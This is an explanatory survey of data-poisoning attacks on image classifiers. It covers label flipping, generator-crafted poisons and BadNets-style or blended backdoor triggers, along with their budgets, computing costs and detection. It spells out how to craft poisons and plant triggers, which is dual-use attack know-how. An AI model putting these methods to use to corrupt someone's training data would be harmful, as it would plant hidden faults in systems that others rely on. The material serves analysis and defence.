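# Data poisoning of image classifiers: attack methods, their cost, and defences

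## What data poisoning is and what it costs an attacker

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of that data, or adds to it, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. Researchers have poisoned spam filters and malware detectors this way, but most of the literature concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. For an image classifier, a poison is a training image, or the label attached to it, that an attacker has altered or added.

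### How an image classifier learns

Most modern image classifiers are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values, the weights. Training sets those weights. The developer starts with images that people have labelled with the correct class. The network turns each image into one score per class, and a loss function turns the mismatch between scores and label into a single number, which is large when the correct class scores badly. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. With loss *L*, weight *w* and step size *η*, the rule is

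*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*.

The developer passes the whole training set through the network many times. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, describes training as a search for the weights that bring the network's outputs closest to the given labels.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, divides the trained network into two parts. The larger part is a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers called its features. The early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and the deeper layers combine these into more abstract patterns. An image's features can be pictured as a point in space, with images that have similar features lying close together. The network's last layer divides that space into regions, one for each class, and the border between two regions is called a decision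 boundary.

### What a poison changes

Training minimises the average loss over the training set, so every image slightly influences the weights. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a toy road-sign classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs with a straight line. Poisoned images placed in the right spots rotate the line until real stop signs fall on the speed-limit side.

A few dozen poisoned images can often affect a classifier trained on tens of thousands, because the clean images do not constrain the decision boundary equally well everywhere. Where few clean images have features near a certain point, a small cluster of poisons can determine which class the network assigns to that region. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that do this by crowding the region around one chosen image with images of the wrong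 class. If the poisons share a pattern that occurs in no clean image, no clean image counteracts what the network learns about that pattern.

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, a better-known attack that alters the images given to a trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. A sticker that makes a car's camera misread a stop sign is an example of evasion. An evasion attacker has to alter every image that the model should get wrong. A poisoner alters the training data before training, so the fault ends up in the weights of a model that somebody else built and trusts.

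### Three goals

The most widely applicable classification of attacks is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. It also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's weights directly and does not need the training data.

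An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy until the model is useless. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one chosen image, which the attacker never alters, while accuracy on other images stays about the same. A backdoor is a learned rule that assigns any image carrying the attacker's trigger, such as a small white square, to a class the attacker chose, while the model classifies other images normally. Vassilev and colleagues group targeted attacks and backdoors as "integrity violations", since in both cases the model still works but gives the attacker the answers they want. Unlike the other attacks in the taxonomy, a backdoor requires the attacker to alter the test image as well as the training data, because the test image must contain the trigger.

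A small experiment shows how differently availability and backdoor attacks affect the accuracy a victim sees. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 more. For the availability attack, they gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a basic linear method, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.75% to 94.00%. For the backdoor, they stamped a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class 0. With a poison budget of 5% of the training set, logistic regression scored 90.10% on clean test images, one more correct image than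 the unpoisoned model, but put 98.56% of the stamped test images in class 0.

That last figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of triggered test images, that end in the class the attacker wanted. Definitions vary slightly, and the choice can make an attack look more successful. Khan and Abusager left out test images that already belonged to class 0. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has no such exclusion, so with ten equally common classes an accurate, unpoisoned model would score roughly 10% on it. Khan and Abusager's experiment is also limited because it included no neural networks, and its smallest poisoning budget, 5%, is far larger than most attacks on them use.

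### Labels, starting weights and surrogates

Flipping a label, or stamping an image and relabelling it, produces a dirty-label poison, one whose label is false. A clean-label poison keeps the label that a human would give it. If the victim collects pictures from the web and pays people to label them, the attacker can't supply false labels and has to rely on the picture alone. Some attacks are trivial for an attacker who controls the labels. Vassilev and colleagues point out that inserting several samples with the wrong label is enough to make a model misread one photograph, which is why nearly all research on targeted attacks assumes clean labels.

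The difficulty of an attack also depends on where the victim's training begins. In from-scratch training, the weights start at random values, and the poisons help form the features as the network learns them. In fine-tuning, the victim adapts an already trained network to a new task, but the term's exact meaning varies. Cinà and colleagues use it to mean that the feature extractor stays fixed and only the last layer changes, whereas *Transfer Learning*, an online guide to the technique, reserves it for updating some or all of the extractor too. Attacks are much easier when the extractor is fixed. Many developers start from the same few public networks, so an attacker can download a likely candidate and see in advance where any image will fall in its feature space.

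An attacker who cannot obtain the victim's model can train a surrogate model, craft poisons on it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also succeed against a different model. Cinà and colleagues say that such attacks transfer with high probability under mild conditions, but Goldblum and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which the feature-collision family of attacks was brittle when the victim's network design and training settings were unknown. Both can be true because transfer depends on the attack and the setting. The success rate on the attacker's own surrogate is a poor guide to how well the poisons will transfer.

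### What the budgets and bounds amount to

This research often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and ship. The pictures are split into 50,000 for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing. The dataset dates from 2009 and is popular in large part because it is small enough for researchers to train hundreds of models on it. The most used subset of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

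The poison budget is the number of poisoned images or their share of the training set, and the same budget can seem larger or smaller depending on which measure is used.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Budget of 1% of the training set | 500 images | about 12,800 images |
| Budget of 0.04% of the training set | 20 images | about 510 images |

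One person with an image editor can make twenty poisoned images in an evening. Twenty images are 0.04% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 0.4% of one class if they all carry the same label. On ImageNet, 0.04% is about 510 images. If those all carried one label, they would equal 39% to 70% of that label's clean images, depending on the class. A percentage that seems negligible for the whole dataset can therefore be obvious to anyone who looks through a single class.

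Clean-label poisons usually have a second limit, the perturbation bound, which is the largest permitted change to any pixel value. A pixel in a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. If a mid-grey pixel starts at (120, 120, 120), each poisoned value must lie between 112 and 128. That leaves 17 options per value and 17³ = 4,913 possible colours, all greys that most people would struggle to tell apart. A black pixel has fewer options because its values cannot go below 0.

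Such a small change is useful because the attacker may apply it to every value in the image, shifting each one in a direction chosen for its effect on training. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of these values. Khan and Abusager's white square, by contrast, changes only 9 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, but it turns black pixels fully white, which is far outside any bound of this kind.

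### Five costs

"How hard is it to poison a classifier?" has no single answer, because the attacker pays in at least five currencies.

To poison a classifier, an attacker first needs a way to get data into its training set. Goldblum and colleagues describe a passive method, in which the attacker puts altered images on the web for a scraper to collect, and an active one, in which the attacker submits samples directly to whoever assembles the dataset. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires this access, although they note that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of some public datasets. The real incidents they list involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from whatever the public sent in. Cinà and colleagues add a case involving images, in which extremists uploaded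 photographs of portable ovens on wheels, tagged as "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. This required no computation or knowledge of the model, only the ability to upload images that the search engine would use.

An attack can be noticed at several points. A person looking through the images may spot a false label or an odd patch, and a statistical filter may flag a group of images as unusual. After training, poor accuracy is likely to expose an availability attack, since lowering accuracy is the aim of such an attack. A model with a backdoor can pass the same accuracy check, as the digit experiment showed.

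An attacker may know the victim's model, training settings and data (the white-box setting), almost nothing about them (black-box), or anything in between. White-box results are useful to defenders as a worst case, but they are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

The number of images an attacker must poison depends heavily on the attacker's goal and on whether the attack changes the labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks by label flipping may require poisoning a large percentage of the training set, and that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned images than dirty-label ones.

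The last cost is the crafting cost, the computing time needed to produce the poisons, including training any models used for the purpose. It is practically zero for a stamped square but can be very large for a carefully optimised poison. The effect of changing a training image shows only after training, so the search for a poison is a two-level optimisation problem, with the victim's training run nested inside the attacker's own calculation. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack that approximates this calculation on many networks at once, needed numerous graphics processors to run efficiently, according to Goldblum and colleagues.

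Reducing one of these demands on the attacker often increases another. An attacker who lacks knowledge can train surrogate models, but this takes computing time. One who cannot change the labels may have to insert more images. Poisoning more images raises the chance of success but also gives a filter more to find. According to Cinà and colleagues, triggers take little computing but may be less effective and easier to detect, while the reverse holds for optimised poisons. Khan and Abusager's results cast some doubt on the claim about effectiveness, since their plain white square worked on at least 96.67% of triggered images in every condition they tried. The square's main drawbacks for the attacker are that it is visible and requires control of the labels.

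The total work of crafting an attack also depends on how often the attacker has to repeat it. Once attackers have chosen a trigger, they can stamp it onto any number of images without further crafting, and it works on any test image that carries it. An optimised targeted attack is made for one target image, so the attacker generally has to repeat the computation for each new target.

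## Generators that produce poisons faster than optimisation

Most of the computation needed to craft an optimised poison goes into the training run nested inside the attacker's calculation. From 2017 on, several research groups tried to reduce that computation by training a second neural network, a generator, to output the poisons. The best-known result is a 239-fold speed-up, though much of it comes from comparison with a slow baseline. Most of this work concerns availability attacks on small networks, and nearly all of it dates from before 2025.

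### One optimisation problem inside another

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, wrote down the attacker's problem in a form that later work kept. The attacker has one poison to place, with a fixed false label and pixel values *x*. They also hold some clean images, called validation images, on which they measure the damage. The problem is then:

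choose *x* to maximise *E*(*ŵ*(*x*)), where *ŵ*(*x*) is the set of weights *w* that minimises *L*(clean data + *x*, *w*).

*L* is the victim's training loss and *E* is the loss on the validation images. This is the two-level problem, also called bilevel. Trying pixel values blindly would take a full training run per try, so the attacker wants the slope of *E* with respect to *x*, which shows how to change every pixel at once. That slope is the product of two factors: how the validation loss changes with the weights, which is easy to compute, and how the trained weights change with the poison, which is the only hard part.

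Even the second factor is easy to compute in a toy case. Suppose the model is a single number, and training sets it to the average of the training values. With 100 clean values and one poison, raising the poison by 1 raises the average by 1/101. This follows from the formula for the average, without any retraining.

The method from the toy case also works on a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its training problem is convex, so any local minimum of the loss is also the global minimum. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training images at the margin or on the wrong side of it. As long as a small change to the poison leaves the set of support vectors unchanged, the solution shifts smoothly, and a set of linear equations gives the shift exactly. Biggio and colleagues'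 attack computes how the validation loss changes with the poison, moves the poison slightly in the direction that raises the loss, updates the classifier, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

The attack was tested on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, using pairs of digits such as 7 and 1. The classifier trained on 100 images. The attack copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label and then optimised its pixels. In the runs shown, this single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The false label alone raised it much less. During optimisation, the foot of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it resembled a 1, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" grew rounder.

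The attack used one poisoned image for a training set of 100, or about 1%, and it's hard to do that much harm with a smaller share. But the training set was tiny, and results varied widely between repeated runs. The attacker also knew the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues themselves call generally unrealistic.

### Why deep networks make it expensive

For a neural network, no simple formula says how the trained weights respond to a poison. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain what the exact calculation would involve. When the poison affects the validation loss only through the weights, the slope is

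∂*E*/∂*x* = − *M* · *H*⁻¹ · *g*.

*g* is the slope of the validation loss with respect to the weights, and *M* measures how the poison's pixels change the slope of the training loss. *H* is a table of second derivatives, with one row and one column for every weight in the model. With *p* weights, storing *H* takes memory proportional to *p*², and inverting it takes time proportional to *p*³. The attacked network had more than 450,000 weights, so its table would have about 200 billion entries and take up roughly 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. The attacker would have to recompute it every time the poison changed. Known methods avoid building the table, but they assume that training has reached an exact minimum, and developers usually stop training a deep network well before that.

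In back-gradient optimisation, the attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps and treats the result as fully trained, rather than finding the exact minimum of the training loss. The algorithm then goes back through those steps from last to first, adding up how much the poison's pixels influenced each one. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm recovers each earlier set by undoing the update that followed. The time to compute each gradient grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

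This made the calculation possible, but the attack barely worked on the deep network. Against logistic regression trained on 1,000 digit images, poisons amounting to less than 6% of the training set almost doubled the error rate. Against the network, 10 poisons among 1,000 images raised the error slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. In the same set-up, 10 poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons crafted on logistic regression had no effect when transferred to the network.

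Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, later tested back-gradient optimisation on the full MNIST dataset, with a poisoning budget of 3% of the training set. Against a small convolutional network, it ran for 2,153 hours, about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. They left it out of their CIFAR-10 tests because it required too much computation. The method is slow partly because it crafts poisons one at a time, so its running time grows in proportion to the budget.

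### An autoencoder in place of the gradient

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of crafting a poison. The first, called the direct gradient method, starts with a trained victim model and a clean image under a false label. The victim takes one training step on that image, and the attacker measures the loss on a group of clean images. The attacker then changes a single pixel value slightly, repeats the training step and the measurement, and records whether the loss rose or fell. For a CIFAR-10 image, one round takes 3,072 such trials. At the end of the round, the attacker moves every value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then starts the next round.

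The second method uses an autoencoder, a network that turns an image into an internal code and rebuilds an image from it. In each round, the autoencoder outputs a candidate poison, the victim takes one training step on it, and the attacker measures the loss on the clean group. The attacker rewards a rise in loss since the last round and combines that reward with gradients from the victim model to adjust the autoencoder's weights. Each round needs only one update of the victim instead of thousands. The gradients measure how the loss depends on the clean images rather than on the poison, so the method follows a proxy for the gradient in the two-level problem.

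Yang and colleagues timed both methods on one graphics processor. The MNIST victim was a small two-layer network with 96.82% accuracy before the attack, and the CIFAR-10 victim was a small convolutional network with 71.20%. They varied the number of clean images the attacker uses to measure the loss.

| Dataset | Clean images per measurement | Direct method, seconds per poison | Generator, seconds per poison | Speed-up | Lowest accuracy, direct / generator |
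|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 3,447.8 | 14.40 | 239× | 20.51% / 20.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 580.70 | 11.69 | 50× | 20.91% / 20.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 259.60 | 12.56 | 21× | 20.81% / 23.40% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 345.85 | 3.88 | 89× | 8.84% / 16.59% |
| MNIST | 100 | 36.18 | 3.41 | 11× | 9.64% / 17.03% |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.18 | 3.84 | 1.09× | 9.67% / 16.41% |

The direct method takes an average of 3,447.8 seconds per poison, so it would take about 20 days to craft 500 poisons (1% of the CIFAR-10 training set), whereas the generator would take two hours. These estimates assume that every poison takes the average time and that the attacker makes them one by one on a single processor.

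### How much of the speed-up is real

The results depend on the setting. In the bottom row, which covers MNIST with ten clean images per measurement, the generator is 9% faster than optimisation and does less damage.

In the CIFAR-10 rows, measuring the loss on 1,000 clean images instead of 10 made the direct method 13 times slower but barely changed the victim's accuracy, which was 20.5% instead of 20.8%. An attacker would have had little reason to choose the larger group. A fair comparison uses the fastest run of each method that reaches about 21% accuracy, which took 259.6 seconds for the direct method and 11.69 seconds for the generator. On that comparison the generator is 22 times faster, and the direct method would make the 500 poisons in a day and a half instead of 20 days.

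Even that baseline is slow, because Yang and colleagues nudged pixels one at a time. They thought the required second derivatives were too difficult to compute with backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding gradients in a network. But software can compute the product of a second-derivative table and a vector without building the table, using about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Muñoz-González and colleagues used this technique in their back-gradient paper later the same year, crediting it to a 1994 publication. An attacker who used it could replace the 3,072 trials per round with a few gradient computations. Nobody seems to have timed Yang and colleagues' generator against this faster baseline, and most of its speed advantage might disappear.

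It's also unclear whether Yang and colleagues' timings include training the generator. The published algorithm lists that step under preprocessing, and the text describes the autoencoder as "pre-trained", while the table gives the average time to generate one poison. On CIFAR-10 this hardly matters, because the generator saves about four minutes per poison even against the fastest direct run, so it would make up for an hour of preparation after 15 poisons. In the last MNIST setting it saves a third of a second per poison, so making up for ten minutes of preparation would take more than 1,700 poisons.

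The damage figures need more caution than the timings. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim model's structure and exact weights. More importantly, the victim in their experiments takes a training step on one mislabelled image, with no clean images to offset its effect on the weights. In one MNIST setting, an unoptimised mislabelled image cut accuracy from 96.82% to about 70%. A single bad label would not cause a drop like that in a model trained from scratch on 50,000 images. Yang and colleagues expect regular retraining on a larger scale to weaken the attack. Their results apply to a model that learns continuously from incoming images and gives each one a great deal of weight.

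Secondary accounts tend to omit these conditions. In their survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) repeat the factor of 239 and report an "accuracy degradation" of 91.1% for the direct method and 83.4% for the generator. Those numbers match the final error rates on MNIST, but accuracy fell by about 88 and 80 percentage points respectively.

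### Generators that imitate clean images

Yang and colleagues' method does not require the poisons to look like genuine data. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) added this requirement. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones, so the generator learns to make more realistic images. The paper's version, pGAN, has a third network, a classifier that stands in for the victim and trains on a mixture of real images and poisons.

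The generator adjusts its weights to minimise

*α* · *V* + (1 − *α*) · *W*,

where *V* is high when the discriminator succeeds, *W* is the classifier's training loss with a minus sign, and *α* lies between 0 and 1. With *α* = 1 the classifier drops out and pGAN is an ordinary GAN, whose images are realistic and harmless. With *α* = 0 the generator pursues damage alone. In between, the attacker trades damage for a lower risk of detection.

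This design avoids the two-level problem by updating the three networks in turn, without computing how the trained weights respond to a poison. But pGAN's generator raises the classifier's loss on the poisons themselves, whereas the attacker in the original problem raises the loss on clean validation images. Lu and colleagues warn about attacks like this, in which attacker and victim share one loss function, because that loss need not reflect the effect on test data. In their MNIST tests, an older attack of the same type slightly improved the neural networks' accuracy.

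pGAN did do damage, but it needed a lot of poisons. In a two-class task with the digits 3 and 5, the researchers labelled all the poisons "5" and raised the error rate from 2.5% to more than 12% with a budget of 40% of the training set. The training set had 500 images per class, and the poisons replaced genuine 5s, so at that budget about 400 of the 500 images labelled "5" were fakes. With the share of poisons held at 20%, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

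An attack with a narrower goal needed fewer poisoned images. pGAN was trained against a surrogate classifier that distinguished only 3s from 5s, and its poisons were then added to the training data of a ten-digit classifier. With 4% of the 10,000 training images poisoned, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rate rose only slightly. This attack falls between an availability attack and a targeted one, since it degrades one class and leaves the others mostly unaffected.

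They considered the optimal two-level attacks too computationally demanding to run at this scale, so they compared pGAN with a cautious form of label flipping, which it beat. They also expected plain label flipping to do more damage than pGAN against a victim with no defences. The generator's advantage here is that its poisons are less conspicuous, so an attacker who doesn't care about detection could skip it. GANs can also need a lot of computing power, which Ramirez and colleagues list as the main disadvantage of DeepPoison, a later GAN that reached an attack success rate of up to 91.74% with 7% of the training samples poisoned.

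### Doing without the two-level problem

Poisoning a simple classifier may not require solving the two-level optimisation problem. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether linear classifiers could be poisoned without it. Biggio had introduced the two-level approach against support vector machines nine years earlier.

One heuristic puts the poison where images of one class are most densely packed and labels it as the other class. A linear classifier handles false labels deep inside a class poorly because its boundary is straight. The attacker estimates density from a sample of images, without training a model or seeing the victim's weights or training set. A second shortcut builds each poison as a weighted blend of a few existing images, so the attacker adjusts at most a few dozen numbers instead of every pixel value.

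On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the faster method did comparable, and sometimes greater, damage than the two-level attacks, even though the two-level calculation puts the best poison in a completely different region in a two-dimensional example. On MNIST, crafting 100 poisons took about 11 seconds, against 123 to 460 seconds for the two-level attacks. On CIFAR-10, crafting 75 poisons took 6 to 9 seconds, while the two-level attack took 40 to 116 seconds against a support vector machine and 1.8 to 4.9 hours against logistic regression.

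The largest of these gaps is a factor of about 2,600, more than ten times Yang and colleagues' headline figure, and the method uses no neural network. But the same heuristic was only six times faster in another row of the same comparison, and almost all of the variation came from the baseline, so speed-up factors in general deserve less weight. The experiments were also small, with 300 or 400 clean training images, and poisons made up 20% of the final training set. Cinà and colleagues left nonlinear classifiers to future work, so the heuristic does not yet cover the harder case of deep networks. For that case, they fairly point out that Yang and colleagues' generator still has to update the victim model in every round.

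### Generators tested on a freshly trained victim

Lu and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem and trained a generator that outputs all the poisons in one pass. The training gradient accounts for how the victim's weights respond to the poisons, a term that earlier generators left out. They approximate this term without building the matrix of second derivatives. The generator alters existing training images and keeps their labels. Because the attacker optimises the generator's weights and not the individual images, running time does not grow with the number of poisons. Crafting 10,000 takes about as long as crafting 100, which is more useful to an attacker than high speed per image.

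They also tested the poisons much more strictly than Yang and colleagues had, by adding them to the clean data and training the victim from scratch. On MNIST, the generator took 75 hours against the convolutional network. Back-gradient optimisation took 29 times as long and did about a twelfth of the damage. Still, the generator's poisons, amounting to 3% of the training set, or 1,260 images, lowered the victim's accuracy by only 1.11 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the generator did more harm than MetaPoison, which they had adapted from targeted attacks, but took longer.

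The newest result in this line, *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026), keeps the structure of Lu and colleagues' attack but replaces its slowest part, the repeated calculation with second derivatives. The replacement is an approximation called KFAC, which handles each layer of the network separately and represents the layer's table of second derivatives with two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table has a trillion entries. The two small tables have two million entries in total, and inverting them takes little computation.

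The table below covers the tests in which the victim trained from scratch on the poisoned data, all with a budget of 3% of the training set.

| Source | Victim | Method | Crafting time | Accuracy lost, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional network | Flipped labels | None | 0.01 |
| | | Back-gradient optimisation | 2,153 hours | 0.09 |
| | | Generator | 75 hours | 1.11 |
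| Lu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Flipped labels | None | 0.45 |
| | | Generator, on 8 processors | 42 hours | 4.29 |
| Lu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | Flipped labels | None | 0.16 |
| | | Generator, on 8 processors | 162 hours | 5.54 |
| Liao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Flipped labels | None | 0.17 |
| | | Lu and colleagues' attack | 21.5 hours | 2.04 |
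| | | The same with KFAC | 6.2 hours | 3.44 |

KFAC cut the crafting time by more than two thirds and increased the damage. Lu and colleagues exclude the generator's pretraining time from the hours in their rows on the grounds that pretraining is the same for every method, although back-gradient optimisation has no generator to pretrain. The two papers also report different results for the original attack on CIFAR-10 (4.29 points in one, 2.04 in the other), perhaps because their victim networks differed.

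In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the victim model lost 50 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 to one poison at a time. A victim that trains from scratch on clean and poisoned images together loses between 2 and 6 points to more than a thousand poisons. The way the victim trains explains far more of that difference than the quality of the poisons does. On present evidence, an attacker with a 3% poisoning budget can make an image classifier only slightly worse, even with hours or days of computing.

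*VAGUEGAN* (2025) uses a poison-generating network to attack systems that generate images rather than classifiers. DeepConfuse, an older method described in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), trains an encoder-decoder network to add noise to a whole dataset. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) traces the two-level approach from back-gradient optimisation to the more scalable MetaPoison, neither of which uses a generator.

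## Stamped triggers with false labels

A backdoor built on false labels takes almost no computing, whereas the generators in the previous section took hours or days to lower a classifier's accuracy by a few points. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied some training images, stamped the same small pattern on each copy, relabelled the copies as a chosen class, and added them to the training set.

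### Digits and stop signs

Gu and colleagues first attacked a small convolutional network that classified 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean images. They tested all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. Even in the worst case, the backdoor failed on only 0.09% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger raised the predicted digit by one, so that a stamped 3 was classified as a 4. The network had to recognise the digit to give the intended wrong answer, which it did on more than 99% of triggered images.

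The next attack targeted a network that finds road signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Its training data came from a set of 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the network classified 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

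Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without the backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it, which Gu and colleagues considered good enough to pass a validation test. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the class that received the false labels, fell from 88.3% to 76.3% with the bomb trigger and by 4 to 5 points with the other two, so a victim who checked each class separately might have noticed.

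The attacker in these experiments also had more power than a poisoner usually has. Gu and colleagues imagined a company that trains the model for the victim, and in some digit experiments they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. The smallest amount of poisoned data they highlight is 10% of the training set. Their results show that an ordinary network can contain a backdoor, but are little help in estimating how few images an outsider would need.

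### Why the network learns the trigger

Logistic regression shows the mechanism most simply. The model's score for class *c* is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the slope of the loss with respect to the weight that connects pixel *i* to class *c* is

∂*L*/∂*w*(*c*, *i*) = (*p*(*c*) − *y*(*c*)) · *x*(*i*).

Here *x*(*i*) is the pixel's value, *p*(*c*) is the probability the model gives to class *c*, and *y*(*c*) is 1 if the label is *c* and 0 otherwise. If the trigger pixel is black in every clean image, *x*(*i*) and the slope are both 0, so clean images never change the trigger pixel's weight for class *c*. Every poison labelled *c* increases it. The weights on other pixels get conflicting updates, because a stamped 7 labelled "0" moves them in the opposite direction from thousands of clean 7s. As the trigger weight grows, *p*(*c*) approaches 1 on the poisons, and their influence on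 the other weights fades.

The same formula explains the normal accuracy on clean images. When the trigger pixel is black, its weight is multiplied by zero and adds nothing to the score.

Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit network responded specifically to the trigger, even though a deep network has no single weight for the corner pixel. In their road-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present.

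Networks also tend to rely on simple cues, a tendency called the simplicity bias, and a fixed stamp is about as simple a cue as an image can contain. This bias can lead to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a spurious feature instead of one that generalises. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks relied on some cues over others, such as colour over orientation. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) paired MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 pictures so that either half of the image predicted the label. A standard network relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the pictures. Changing the network's activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) shifted this bias, so it isn't an unavoidable result of gradient descent.

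### Faint patterns and small numbers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few images. Their victims were face-recognition networks, with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Instead of stamping a patch, they blended a pattern into the whole picture:

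poisoned pixel = *a* · pattern + (1 − *a*) · original pixel.

With *a* = 0.1, a pattern value of 220 turns an original value of 120 into 130. The pattern was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and noise was harder to see at the same strength.

The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training images, which someone may inspect, and make it stronger at test time. With 115 poisoned images carrying faint noise, the attack success rate was 1.8% when the test pattern was half as strong as in training, 54% at equal strength and 97% at two and a half times the strength. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for the unpoisoned model.

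A budget of 115 poisoned images is about 0.02% of the training set. But the average person in the dataset had only about 470 images, so the poisoned images would make up roughly a fifth of those under the target's name. Someone who looked through the images under that name would find many photos of other people.

Chen and colleagues also used glasses as a trigger. Pasting medium-sized glasses onto 57 faces gave a success rate of about 90%. When they made the glasses faint in training, success depended heavily on the pattern. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images still gave more than 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. Five poisoned images were enough for a narrower attack that gave a false name to slightly noisy copies of one photograph. This worked in all ten trials, but only for that photograph and close variants, so it is closer to a targeted attack than to a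 general backdoor.

A pretrained network could make the attack harder or easier, depending on the trigger. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a face network, the attack took 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.7% success with the cartoon trigger, but only 11 to reach 99.9% with the random noise.

### What the attacker pays

Crafting the poisoned images takes almost no computation and requires no surrogate model. Stamping copies a few pixel values, and blending takes one weighted average per value. Blending a trigger into a thousand images of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 150 million small calculations, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second.

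The false label is much harder to hide than the trigger. An attacker can make the trigger a faint pattern, but a reviewer can still see that the picture and its label disagree. Software may catch the poisons too. Chen and colleagues tried deleting the 5% of training images farthest from the average image, which removed none of the poisons, but that filter uses only raw pixels. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that filters based on a network's internal features work against many attacks that combine a patch with a false label. Attackers can avoid the mismatch by keeping the correct labels, but such poisons are harder to craft.

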